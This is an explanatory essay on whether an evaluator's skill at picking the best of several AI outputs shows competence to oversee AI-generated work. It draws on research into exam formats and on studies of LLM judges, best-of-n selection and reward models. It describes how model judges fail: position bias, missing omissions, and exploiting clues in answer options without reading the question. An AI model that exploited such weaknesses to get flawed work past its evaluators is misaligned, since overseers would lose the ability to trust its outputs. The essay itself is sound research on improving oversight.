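# Does Skill at Picking the Best Output Imply Competence to Oversee AI-Generated Work?

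## Picking, checking and producing as separate tasks

AI systems now write code, medical notes and business documents faster than people can read them closely. A common response is to have the system produce several versions of the same work and keep the best one. The person or AI model that evaluates the versions is the judge, and the AI model that writes them is the generator.

Whether skill at picking the best output implies competence to oversee the work depends on how much picking has in common with the other things an overseer does. A judge who usually picks the best output seems to understand the work, so it is tempting to infer that the judge can oversee it. This is partly because good picks are easy to count, while competence to oversee is hard to observe until something goes wrong.

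### The tasks

Selection means choosing one output from a set of candidates. Verification means deciding whether a single output meets a standard, without comparing it to others. Production means making a piece of work without seeing any candidates, as when answering an essay question rather than a multiple-choice one. Two further tasks, finding a fault and repairing it, fall between verification and production.

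| Task | What the judge receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The assignment and several candidates | Naming the best candidate, even if all are poor |
| Verification | The assignment, one output and a standard | Accepting the output if it meets the standard, rejecting it if not |
| Finding a fault | The assignment and one output | Identifying a real fault and where it lies |
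| Repair | A faulty output, sometimes with a description of the fault | A corrected output that meets the standard |
| Production | The assignment alone | A new output that meets the standard |

A judge can select an output just by comparing the candidates, but verifying an output requires deciding whether it is sound by an absolute standard. The error in selection is picking a worse candidate. In verification, a judge may either accept faulty work or reject sound work, and one of these errors can do much more harm than the other.

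Oversight covers more than any single row of the table. An overseer is responsible for accepting, rejecting or correcting work, which includes noticing when no candidate is acceptable. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026), a conceptual essay on cheap machine evaluation, groups ranking, selection and verification as "evaluation", meaning assessment against a criterion. It separates evaluation from deciding which considerations matter, and from deciding whether they justify committing an organisation to act. An overseer may have to do all three.

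There is some evidence that a model's reliability can differ between picking and checking. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, had six AI models judge German hospital documents in three formats: scoring one text, choosing between two, and flagging harmful errors as present or absent. No setup was reliable in all three, and choosing was the weakest format. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with experts and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached 0.20 to 0.50 when choosing and 0.52 to 0.88 when flagging errors. The formats used different kinds of document, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that picking is just an easier form of checking.

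Finding a fault and repairing it may also be separate skills. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Framing, Judging, Steering*, argue that a student can diagnose an AI model's mistake accurately and then give it a correction too vague to help. In their test on AI-simulated learners, the scores for diagnosis and correction each changed with the skill that the researchers varied. This shows that the two skills can be measured separately, but not how far they differ in people.

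### Four refund functions

Suppose an online shop asks a coding model for a function that calculates the refund when a customer returns something. The shop's policy has four parts. The customer gets back the price paid after any discount. The return must arrive within 30 days, including day 30. The refund covers only the items returned. The shop also subtracts anything it has already refunded on the order, for example as compensation for late delivery.

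The model writes four versions. The table shows what each would pay, in dollars, on five orders.

| Order | Correct refund | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $80 jacket, returned on day 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One $100 jacket discounted to $80, returned on day 10 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One $80 jacket, returned on day 30 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Two $80 jackets, one returned on day 10 | 80 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 80 |
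| One $80 jacket, returned on day 10, with $30 already refunded | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A judge reads the code and ranks the versions D, C, B, A, from best to worst. The ranking is correct because each version handles every order that the one below it handles, plus one more. If the shop shows the judge the versions two at a time, the judge picks the better one in all six pairs.

The shop then wants to know whether D can go live. The judge sees that D handles discounts, dates and item counts correctly, and approves it. From then on, the shop overpays every customer who returns an item after getting a partial refund on it.

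Nothing in the ranking indicated this. The four versions differ on discounts, dates and item counts, so comparing them draws the judge's attention to those points. They are all the same on earlier refunds, so the judge has to think of the missing case unprompted. The ranking will be the same whether or not the judge has thought of it, but only a judge who has will reject D.

A judge who knew that the line was missing could repair D with about one line of code. Someone producing the function from scratch might or might not make the same mistake. A person who worked down the policy while writing could hardly overlook its fourth part, but one who wrote from a general idea of how refunds work could leave out the same part as the model.

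*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives some evidence on how likely four versions are to share an omission. AI coding agents wrote programs to one specification, and the 48 that passed an entry test were run on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them. However, 27 of the 48 never failed, so four programs drawn at random from this pool would all be faulty only about 3 percent of the time.

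That figure comes from a mixture of agents and models, but candidates for selection often come from a single model, which probably makes things worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models, many of them small or now dated, on 224 contest problems. Programs by the same model overlapped in their failures more than programs by different models, and the overlap grew on edge cases. These are unusual inputs at the limits of what a program has to handle, such as an order with an earlier partial refund.

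It is also plausible that judges, at least AI judges, are worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took sound clinical notes and made a flawed copy of each, either by removing a fact or by adding or altering one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions. People may have less of this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective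 errors.

### Where AI development uses selection

The simplest use of picking is best-of-n, in which a generator produces n candidates and the system keeps the one that a judge rates highest. The judge can be the user, as in OpenAI's announcement *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, which describes a coding agent that produces several responses to a single task so that the user can pick the best approach. The judge can also be another model. The AI code editor Cursor added a feature that waits for several coding agents to finish the same job, then recommends one solution and explains the choice in a comment.

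Landesberg (2026) points out in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that best-of-n depends on how the judge ranks the candidates. The absolute scores do not matter. A judge who scores refund function D above the other three will keep D whether D gets 95 points out of 100 or 40. Some systems let the judge decline to choose. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a "no preference" answer because two candidates may be equally correct or equally incorrect. This spares the judge a meaningless choice, but the judge gives the same answer for two excellent candidates as for two broken ones.

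The other main use is preference labelling, in which a judge records which of two outputs they prefer. Developers collect these labels to train or evaluate models. The refund functions would yield six labels, one for each pair (D over C, D over B, and so on). All six would be correct, but none would contain any information about earlier refunds.

Developers often use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any single output a numerical score. They can use the score to rank candidates in best-of-n, or they can train a generator to produce outputs that score higher. The score looks like an assessment of one output on its own, but the labels recorded only comparisons between outputs.

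Human judges supplied the first preference labels and remain the usual reference point, but they are slow and expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, far more than clinicians could review. Developers therefore also use model judges, which are general-purpose AI models instructed to evaluate another system's output. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), such a judge receives one output, a pair or a longer list, along with some criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It may return a score, a ranking or a label, with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

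A model judge of this kind applies written criteria that a person can inspect, whereas a reward model, as Abou Mrad and colleagues note, scores outputs without them. Either can replace human judges on a large scale, which also spreads its mistakes. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust a model's comparisons, is motivated by the concern that even a small rate of systematic errors can distort both rankings and training.

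### Three versions of the claim

People who infer oversight competence from good picks may have any of three claims in mind.

The most modest claim is that selection skill is some evidence of competence to oversee. This seems hard to deny outright. To rank refund function B above A for the right reason, a judge has to recognise that A mishandles discounts, and recognising faults is a large part of oversight. But if better code also tends to be tidier, a judge who merely likes tidy code will build up a good record for the wrong reason. How strongly a record supports competence to oversee therefore depends on what produced it. The reliability of the models that Pakull and colleagues tested varied from one format to another, which suggests that a good record may be weak evidence outside the format it came from.

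A stronger claim is that a judge who picks well needs nothing more in order to oversee. This is attractive because recognising good work can take much less effort than producing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that caught a large share of the serious faults people had already confirmed, even when it used a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. If judging work takes that much less effort than producing it, a good picker with a varied set of candidates might do most of an overseer's job without being able to write the code. But the reviewer was checking code rather than choosing between candidates, it had access to the whole codebase and could run programs, and the test could not count faults that nobody had found.

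The refund example, where a perfect picker approves faulty code, counts against the claim that skill at picking is sufficient for checking. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a similar real case from an evaluation of AI advice on children's health. Model judges agreed with physicians when rating answers on a graded safety scale, but when the same evaluation called for a pass or a fail, they passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Rating on a scale is not quite the same as picking from a set, but in both tasks a judge can get the order roughly right and still put the line between acceptable and unacceptable in the wrong place.

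The last claim is that if a judge became less competent to oversee, the judge's picks would get worse and so reveal the decline. One can believe this while doubting that good picks prove competence, because worsening picks can still be a useful warning sign. Such a decline is a common worry. The working paper *Can You Judge without Doing?* gives the example of students who never write code and so may become unable to judge the code an AI writes for them, though it also observes that film critics assess camerawork without operating cameras. Picks are convenient to monitor because they accumulate during ordinary work. A judge who forgot how discounts affect refunds would begin to confuse versions A and B, and someone comparing the picks with the correct ranking would notice.

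A judge's picks can reveal the loss of an ability only if picking uses that ability. For example, a judge might once have checked every refund function for earlier partial refunds, but gradually stopped thinking of them after months of choosing among versions that never mention them. That judge would have rejected D a year ago and would approve it today, but would rank the versions D, C, B, A in both years.

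## How closely choosing scores track producing scores

The refund judge, who ranks four functions perfectly and then approves a faulty one, may be an unusual case. For about a century, researchers have compared selected-response tests, such as multiple choice, with constructed-response tests, in which examinees write their own answers, from a few words to an essay or a program. People who do well on one kind generally do well on the other. If this holds for people who judge AI work, a good picker can probably also do the work, and someone who can do the work seems well placed to oversee it. This correlation is probably the strongest evidence for inferring competence from good picks.

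### One ability or two

Researchers ask whether the two formats measure the same construct, meaning the underlying ability that a test's designers want to measure. The usual evidence is the correlation between people's scores on the two tests, which is 1 when the scores line up perfectly and 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other.

In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) took two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions and wrote each set in three formats: constructed response, ordinary multiple choice, and a variant in which examinees cross out the options they believe to be wrong. They gave the resulting twelve tests to 199 eighth-grade pupils. They found no evidence that the formats measured different things in mathematics, but in verbal comprehension the constructed-response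 version differed from both kinds of multiple choice.

Traub and Fisher also used factor analysis, a method that estimates how many underlying abilities would explain which scores rise and fall together. The two main factors were mathematical and verbal ability. Of the three minor factors, only one looked like an effect of format, and only weakly.

Computer science is closer to the work that AI overseers do. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed scores on the Advanced Placement computer science exam, which American high-school students can take for college credit. They compared whether the scores were better explained by a single ability behind every question or by separate abilities for multiple-choice and written answers. A single ability was the simplest adequate explanation in each of two random halves of the sample.

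Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, studied the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and United States history. Once they knew a student's multiple-choice score, the written answers added little information. The exams also let students choose which written questions to answer, and a score based only on those choices was almost as informative as a score based on the answers. A student's choice of questions was therefore a good guide to ability in the subject, and a judge's picks could likewise be a good guide to ability without being the same thing as that ability.

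Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis pooled correlations between choosing scores and producing scores. Hift's 2014 review of exam formats in medicine, *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, reports that the average correlation was 0.92 across 21 results in which both formats used identical question text, and 0.85 across 35 results in which the text differed.

If a person's choosing score is one standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84 percent of people, a correlation of 0.92 puts the best estimate of their producing score at 0.92 standard deviations above average. About two-thirds of such people will score within 0.39 standard deviations of that estimate. With a correlation of 0.85, that margin grows to 0.53. So even with a very high correlation, some people choose noticeably better than they produce, but not many choose very well and produce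 badly.

The correlation also seems to depend on the subject. Hift cites high-school exams in which it was 0.94 for algebra and biology, 0.83 for government and 0.74 for English. That fits Traub and Fisher's results and suggests that picks may be a better guide to competence in code than in reports or policy advice. But not every language test shows the gap. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, examined international tests of fourth-graders in reading and mathematics. Among German pupils, the reading scores from both formats correlated about 0.5 with school grades in German, differing by only 0.01. In mathematics, the multiple-choice correlation was 0.02 higher.

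The two formats may agree partly because test designers removed questions that did not fit with the rest. As Schult and Sparfeldt point out, designers of large tests often want every question to measure the same ability, so they drop those that fit badly in trials.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

Even two tests of the same ability will not correlate perfectly, because every score includes some luck. A student may happen to have revised the right chapter, or may misread a question. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck. A reliability of 0.80 means that 80 percent of the variation comes from real differences.

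Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other, so it spreads out both sets of scores without adding to what they have in common. This pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be between two perfectly reliable tests by dividing:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.80, a written test has a reliability of 0.75, and their scores correlate 0.70. The tests' unreliability lowers that correlation. Correcting for it means dividing 0.70 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (√0.60, or about 0.775), which gives about 0.90. The relationship is therefore close, although the uncorrected correlation made it look moderate.

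The correction matters here because written tests tend to be less reliable, especially when they have only a few long answers. Without it, a researcher could easily mistake noisy marking for a difference in ability. But errors in the reliability estimates carry over into the corrected correlation. If the written test in the example had a reliability of 0.60 instead of 0.75, the corrected correlation would be 1.01, which is impossible. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* recommends reporting such a result as 1.0.

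Schumacker also repeats a warning that the correction does not make the original measures any better at predicting. The corrected figure of 0.90 is the right one for asking whether choosing and producing draw on the same ability. But a company that wants to estimate one judge's producing ability from their picks has only the actual record, luck included. The right figure is then 0.70, and the margin around the estimate is about 0.71 standard deviations instead of about 0.43. If the record covers only a few dozen picks, its reliability may be well below 0.80, and the prediction will be weaker still.

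### The same questions with and without options

In many of these comparisons, the two formats asked different questions, or the same people answered the same question twice. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* by assigning formats at random. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam and made a second version of each by deleting the options and adjusting the wording at the end. For example, instead of picking the most likely diagnosis from a list, test takers had to name it.

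Over twelve months, each medical student who sat an internal medicine exam received four of these questions, two in each format, and never the same question in both. The exam typically counted towards their grades, so they had good reason to try. Written answers could be up to 60 characters long. On average, 176 students answered each written question.

Three physicians then read a sample of the written answers and discarded 29 of the 100 questions because they were too ambiguous to mark. With the options in front of them, students could tell what sort of answer the examiner wanted. If a question asks for the best next step in diagnosis and lists five laboratory tests, a student knows to name a laboratory test. Without the list, many other answers may be defensible. All 100 questions had already passed the checks for a national exam, so careless writing does not explain the ambiguity.

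On the remaining 71 questions, students got 80 percent right when they chose an answer and 65 percent when they produced one. Random guessing could explain very little of that gap. Producing an answer also took longer, an average of 105 seconds against 83 for choosing one. Typing 60 characters takes less than the extra 22 seconds, so the students were probably also thinking more.

Even so, the two formats separated strong students from weak ones about equally well. The discrimination index, which is the correlation between getting one question right and doing well on the whole exam, averaged 0.18 for choosing and 0.19 for producing. The rest of the exam was multiple choice, so written answers predicted multiple-choice performance at least as well as other multiple-choice answers did. Mee and colleagues conclude that the formats measure very similar abilities on somewhat different scales.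 That seems fair, but each student answered only two questions per format, so the study does not directly show how closely one person's scores in the two formats agree.

Individual questions varied more than the averages suggest. Thirteen of the 71 were easier when students had to produce the answer than when they chose it from a list. Earlier researchers had proposed that a very tempting wrong option causes this, but Mee and colleagues found no clear support for that explanation. Four other questions were fairly hard as multiple choice and became very hard without options. One of them asked for the most appropriate next step in diagnosis, and the right answer was that the patient needed no further testing. Students who weren't prompted to consider that option could easily assume that the question called for a test.

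The gap on a single question can be much larger than 15 percentage points. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) gave 266 medical students the same 15 questions twice, first for written answers and then as multiple choice. One question concerned a patient who might have diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only 42 students wrote that they would test for ketones, but another 165 chose that test when they saw it in a list. Reading the question a second time may have helped some of them. Still, in a hospital it would matter a great deal whether doctors think of the test themselves or only agree to it when someone else suggests it.

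A recent meta-analysis supports a gap between choosing scores and producing scores, though less firmly than its conclusion implies. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) compared scores on multiple-choice questions with scores on questions that call for one to four words. The comparison covered 1,191 people in six groups from only three studies. Scores on written answers were 0.52 standard deviations lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher.

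Most of the uncertainty came from one study, whose students scored about one standard deviation higher on the written questions. When Sher and colleagues removed it, the results from the remaining five groups were very similar, and written scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower. The researchers had planned to test the effect of removing outliers, and the removed study's investigators had marked the written answers by hand, which could have introduced bias. But the clear result comes from only two studies. It agrees with the randomised experiment by Mee and colleagues, which is the better evidence.

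Sher and colleagues also suggest that the lower written scores probably reflect students' independent knowledge more accurately, but lower scores alone don't show this. A written question can be harder because it demands more knowledge or because the student has to guess what the examiner has in mind, as with the 29 questions that the physicians discarded.

### Hift's case for multiple choice

Hift goes further than most and argues that final medical exams could replace their written questions with multiple choice. If the two formats measure nearly the same thing, the more precise one is the better exam. Examiners can fit many more multiple-choice questions into an hour, and they do not disagree about the marks. According to Hift, Lukhele and colleagues found that 75 minutes of multiple choice was as reliable as three hours of written answers. In one final-year medical exam, different markers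 gave significantly different scores on half of the written questions, even though the examiners had carefully prepared the questions and the marking scheme.

Hift thinks that whether a question tests reasoning or memory depends on its quality rather than its format, though many teachers would say that written questions test reasoning and multiple choice tests memory. He gives the example of a young woman with nosebleeds, swollen lymph nodes, a mild fungal infection of the mouth, a rash of small purple spots and a very low platelet count. The student has to say which of five treatments she needs most urgently, and each would be reasonable for some similar patient. Hift argues that no one could recognise the right answer without working out that she probably has HIV, finding the reason her platelets are low, ruling out other complications and deciding which problem comes first. In one comparison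 he cites, more than half of the multiple-choice questions in a set of final exams tested higher-level thinking, compared with a quarter of the written ones.

Hift's most relevant evidence for oversight concerns how students later perform as doctors, which is closer to responsibility for real work than any exam. In one study, five multiple-choice exams predicted later ratings at work better than a single written exam did. In another, a medical school's essay-based exam did not correlate significantly with performance in the first year after graduation, but a later exam that combined short answers with multiple choice did. Neither result isolates the effect of choosing, because the first study compared five multiple-choice exams with only one written exam, and the later exam in the second contained both formats. But the results count against the idea that producing answers in an exam is automatically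 a better sign of practical competence than choosing them.

To explain these results, Hift uses the idea of a mental model, an organised understanding of how the parts of a problem fit together. A competent student reads the case, applies the right mental model and reaches an answer, then finds it among the options. On this account, the student has produced the answer and ticks a box only to report it.

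A judge could pick AI outputs in the same way. An experienced programmer might read the shop's refund policy, work out what the function must do and then look for a version that does it. Those picks would come from real competence, but they would look the same as those of a judge who only compares the versions. Similarly, the high correlations between exam scores make Hift's account plausible for most students on well-made questions, but they do not show how any particular student reached an answer.

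Hift also limits the claim to final exams, rather than tests that help people learn, and accepts that clinical judgement, data gathering and professional attitudes need other forms of assessment. A standard multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer, but a complex real problem may have several solutions or none.

### From examinees to overseers

The exam research gives good support to the claim that picking well is some evidence of competence. In subjects such as computer science and mathematics, the evidence may be quite strong. It is harder to conclude that a good picker is competent to oversee AI-generated work, partly because of what a correlation measures.

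A correlation depends on the order and spacing of people's scores but not on how high the scores are overall. The five imaginary people below have the same average scores as the students in the experiment by Mee and colleagues.

| Person | Correct when choosing (%) | Correct when producing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 75 |
| 3 | 80 | 65 |
| 4 | 70 | 55 |
| 5 | 65 | 50 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1 because everyone scores 15 points lower when producing than when choosing. An employer who wanted the two best producers could identify them from the choosing scores. But if the job requires 70 percent when producing, only two of the four people who reach 70 percent when choosing can do it.

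An exam board can handle this drop by setting a different pass mark for each format. Someone hiring an overseer could in principle do the same, but would need to know how much scores drop between picking and the task in question. Mee and colleagues measured the drop between picking a medical answer and writing one. Their result can't be used to estimate the drop between picking the best of several programs and noticing what all of them leave out.

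The correlation also depends on who takes the tests. School exams cover pupils of all abilities, and large differences in ability are easy to detect in any format. A company choosing an overseer usually compares a narrower group, such as experienced engineers who all pick fairly well. Suppose the correlation is 0.85 in a broad population, and picking scores vary only half as much among the engineers. If the underlying relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the engineers falls to about 0.63. Picking scores are therefore more useful for ruling out very weak candidates than for deciding which of several good ones can be trusted with a risky system.

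The examinees had also usually practised producing work themselves. Students in a year-long computer science course write programs throughout, and what they learn helps them with both parts of the exam. Bennett and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for their result, since a single course gives students little opportunity to become much better at one skill than the other. Children who learn to read and write a language in the same classroom tend to develop both skills together, but many adults can read a foreign language comfortably and can hardly write a paragraph in it. The exam results may therefore not hold for a judge who has only ever picked outputs, or who stopped writing code years ago.

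The student results are an even less certain guide to AI judges. A model does not learn by taking a course with other students, so there is no particular reason to expect its skills to be correlated as theirs are. The models that Pakull and colleagues tested on hospital documents did noticeably better in some formats than in others.

The written answers in the study by Mee and colleagues were also short, no longer than a phrase, and those in the meta-analysis by Sher and colleagues had at most four words. An overseer may have to assess thousands of lines of code or a long report, in which each part can look fine even though the parts do not fit together. Some of the exams do include longer answers, and the results for history and computer science suggest that choosing scores can still predict scores on those answers well. But Schult and Sparfeldt cite a widely used comparison of the formats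 that rates multiple choice as inadequate for testing how well people organise and express ideas.

One older experiment came closer to an overseer's work. *The Relationship of Constrained Free-Response to Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Items* (Bennett, Rock and colleagues, 1989) compared how well computer science students corrected a faulty program with their scores on multiple-choice questions and on writing a program. Half the students, chosen at random, received a program with one bug, and the rest received one with three. A single ability was enough to explain all the scores in the one-bug group. Explaining the scores in the three-bug group took two abilities, although debugging was still significantly related to both of the other tasks.

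Each group worked on only one faulty program, so either the number of bugs or the particular bugs could explain the difference. Extra bugs may make debugging a different kind of task, because someone looking for three bugs has to keep searching after finding the first, which multiple choice never requires. The result shows that findings about simple tasks may not carry over to longer ones, even when the subject and the type of student are the same.

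An expert writes the options for a multiple-choice exam question, includes one right answer, and tries to remove accidental clues, such as a right answer that is longer than the others. Nobody does this for an AI model's candidate outputs, so all of them may be wrong, and tidiness may reveal which one is best.

None of the versions the shop gave its judge was correct. An exam would have included a correct one, a version E that subtracts earlier refunds. A judge comparing D with E would notice the extra line in E, which would bring to mind the case the judge had missed.

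## How seeing the options helps a judge choose

The reminder that version E would give the judge is an example of what exam researchers call cueing, where the options lead an examinee towards an answer, right or wrong. A programmer who writes the function from the policy alone gets no such reminder.

Cueing often works through recognition. In one question from the experiment by Mee and colleagues, the correct answer was that the patient needed no further testing. To write that answer without seeing it listed, a student has to doubt the question's assumption that there is a next test. A student who sees it as an option doesn't have to think of it and only has to decide whether it is true, which still takes medical knowledge.

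*Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (2023) measured how often medical students chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer to the equivalent written question. Students who took the written version first did this on about 20 percent of questions. Those who took the multiple-choice version first did it on only 4 to 8 percent, probably because they remembered the right option and wrote it down later. The 20 percent includes some lucky guesses, so recognition accounts for only part of it.

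Seeing the options can also mislead a judge. The same researchers counted the reverse case, in which a student wrote the correct answer but chose a wrong option. Someone with the right answer in mind may abandon it after seeing a tempting alternative. A polished but faulty AI output could likewise lead a judge to give up a correct idea.

These effects can outlast the test. Little and Bjork (2015), in *Optimizing multiple-choice tests as tools for learning*, found that multiple-choice questions with competitive options can prompt people to recall useful information about the question and related matters. But Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, found that people who had read more wrong options gave more of them as answers on a later test without options, despite a warning not to guess. A judge who reads many flawed programs may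 learn from comparing them but also absorb some of their mistakes.

### Guessing and elimination

Someone who recognises nothing can still guess. Suppose that a share k of examinees know the answer and that the rest pick at random among m options. The share who choose correctly is then

p = k + (1 − k)/m

The students in the experiment by Mee and colleagues got 80 percent right when choosing. If every question had five options, p is 0.80 and m is 5, so k is 0.75. Even after an allowance for blind guessing, they should have known 75 percent of the answers, but they could produce only 65 percent.

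The formula can also start from the produced score. If 65 percent can produce the answer and the other 35 percent guess blindly, 72 percent will choose correctly. For 80 percent to choose correctly, that other 35 percent must pick the answer about 43 percent of the time, more than twice the rate expected from blind guessing.

Elimination could easily account for that. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and ruling out a third raises it to one in two. This takes some knowledge, but less than producing the answer does. Sam and colleagues, quoted by Mee and colleagues, describe using cues to exclude wrong options as an exam technique that raises scores without making students better at diagnosing patients.

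Guessing matters more when there are fewer options, and preference labelling usually involves only two. In that case, a judge who picks the better output 80 percent of the time may know the answer in only 60 percent of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on several benchmarks and shows how much difference correcting for chance agreement makes. On a benchmark of hard questions whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the answer key 66 percent of the time but scored only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

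### Working backwards from an option

In one SAT question, 70 theatre tickets cost $50 in total, at $1 for adults and $0.50 for children, and the student has to find how many were children's tickets. The student can write an equation and solve it, but if 40 is one of the options, they can also just try it. Forty children's tickets cost $20, the other 30 tickets cost $30, and the total is $50. A student who couldn't set up the equation can still get the right answer this way.

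Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve ... SAT-Mathematics Items*, studied how often students use such strategies. For each of ten multiple-choice questions, they wrote a second question with the same mathematics in a different story. They asked 55 high-school students to solve one question from each pair with answer options and the other without, while thinking aloud on video. The students averaged 7.6 correct out of 10 with options and 7.0 without.

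The researchers examined three pairs of questions where the options made a large difference. Students estimated or tried out possible answers, rather than using traditional methods such as writing an equation, in 30 percent of their solutions with options and 19 percent without. Estimating and trying out answers succeeded 53 percent of the time with options and 19 percent without. Most of that difference came from a question with a figure, where many students estimated the answer by eye. A rough estimate is enough to pick the nearest option, but it is usually wrong as a written answer.

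On three other pairs, where the options made little difference to scores, students used such methods almost as often without options (30 percent of solutions) as with them (35 percent). When they had no options, they thought of plausible answers themselves and tested them against the question. So students can work backwards without being given a list. A programmer can do the same by drafting a function, running it on a few orders and revising it.

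The options also helped in a way the test's designers had not intended. A student whose answer was not on the list knew it was wrong and could try again. Students who saw the written versions of the three large-gap questions first gave 43 wrong answers, 22 of which were not among the multiple-choice options. On the multiple-choice version, students who reached those 22 answers would have seen that they were wrong. The researchers could not tell from the videos how often students reacted to finding their answer missing.

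This kind of feedback may explain more than the choice of strategy does. In a follow-up study, *Effects of Response Format on Difficulty of SAT-Mathematics Items*, Katz, Bennett and Berger (2000) concluded that differences in strategy did not account for the effect of format on difficulty. How well students understood the wording of the question seemed to matter more.

The same feedback can mislead someone judging AI outputs. An exam's list of options always contains the right answer, so a student whose answer is missing from it should think again. A judge who correctly works out that the customer with an earlier partial refund is owed $50 may wrongly conclude that the mistake is their own after seeing that all four functions pay $80. Experience with well-made tests could make a judge too quick to abandon their own answer when the candidates agree.

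### Choosing without reading the question

AI models also benefit from options, sometimes without understanding the problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the questions. On new items from TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it chose correctly 83 percent of the time. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten, it chose correctly 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

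Test designers had already tried to prevent such shortcuts. In the original version of TruthfulQA, test takers could often find the right answer by looking for the odd one out, so the designers issued a version with only one wrong option. MMLU-Pro expanded an older test, MMLU, from four options to ten, with an AI model writing the additional wrong ones. That reduced the chance of a lucky guess but seems to have added clues to the right answer. The model that saw only the options scored 39 percent on MMLU. By the guessing formula, it picked correctly by something other than luck on 19 percent of MMLU questions and 34 percent of MMLU-Pro questions.

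The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but it doesn't show whether models use them when they can also read the question. Exploiting the clues fully also took training. The same small model got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues asked it to choose from the options alone without training it first. Reward models could learn such clues, however, because they are trained on many examples of preferred and rejected outputs.

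Candidates in best-of-n may lack some of these clues. If a person wrote the right answer and an AI model wrote the wrong ones, differences in style may reveal the right answer. When one generator writes every candidate, the good and bad ones share a style. They can still differ in other ways, such as how tidy the formatting is or how confident the tone is, and these differences may or may not correlate with quality.

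Chandak and colleagues also gave one model hard mathematics problems with and without options, and measured how well success at choosing matched success at producing, problem by problem. Corrected for chance, the match was only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect. In 85 percent of the mismatches, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer. The 0.26 is not comparable with the high correlations in the exam research, which describe people's total scores rather than single problems. But it is a good reason not to take a correct choice as proof that the model could have solved that problem without options.

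The models behaved rather like the SAT students. They usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their answer was not on the list, they tried again or went through the options one at a time.

### Position, length and citations

The order of the candidates often affects a judge's choice, though it should not. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls it a position flip when swapping two candidates changes which one the judge prefers. On a pair with one correct answer, a judge who flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the order is random, the judge is therefore right on such pairs 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

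A judge can have a respectable record and still flip on many pairs when the order of the outputs is swapped. A judge who picks correctly on 70 percent of pairs whatever the order, and always picks the first output on the other 30 percent, will be right about 85 percent of the time if the order is randomised. The guessing formula gives the same result when k is 0.70 and m is 2, because a fixed preference for one position, though it looks more decisive, is as uninformative as a guess.

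Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50 percent and the share of wins that went to the first position, counting each pair in both orders. It ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points across the 21 models. Larger and newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both recent at the time, still had biases of 8 to 9 points. Two judges had biases above 12 points even though they gave almost the same verdicts every time they repeated a comparison. Repeating a judgement can reveal random error but not systematic error, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, so it would not expose a judge who always prefers the first output.

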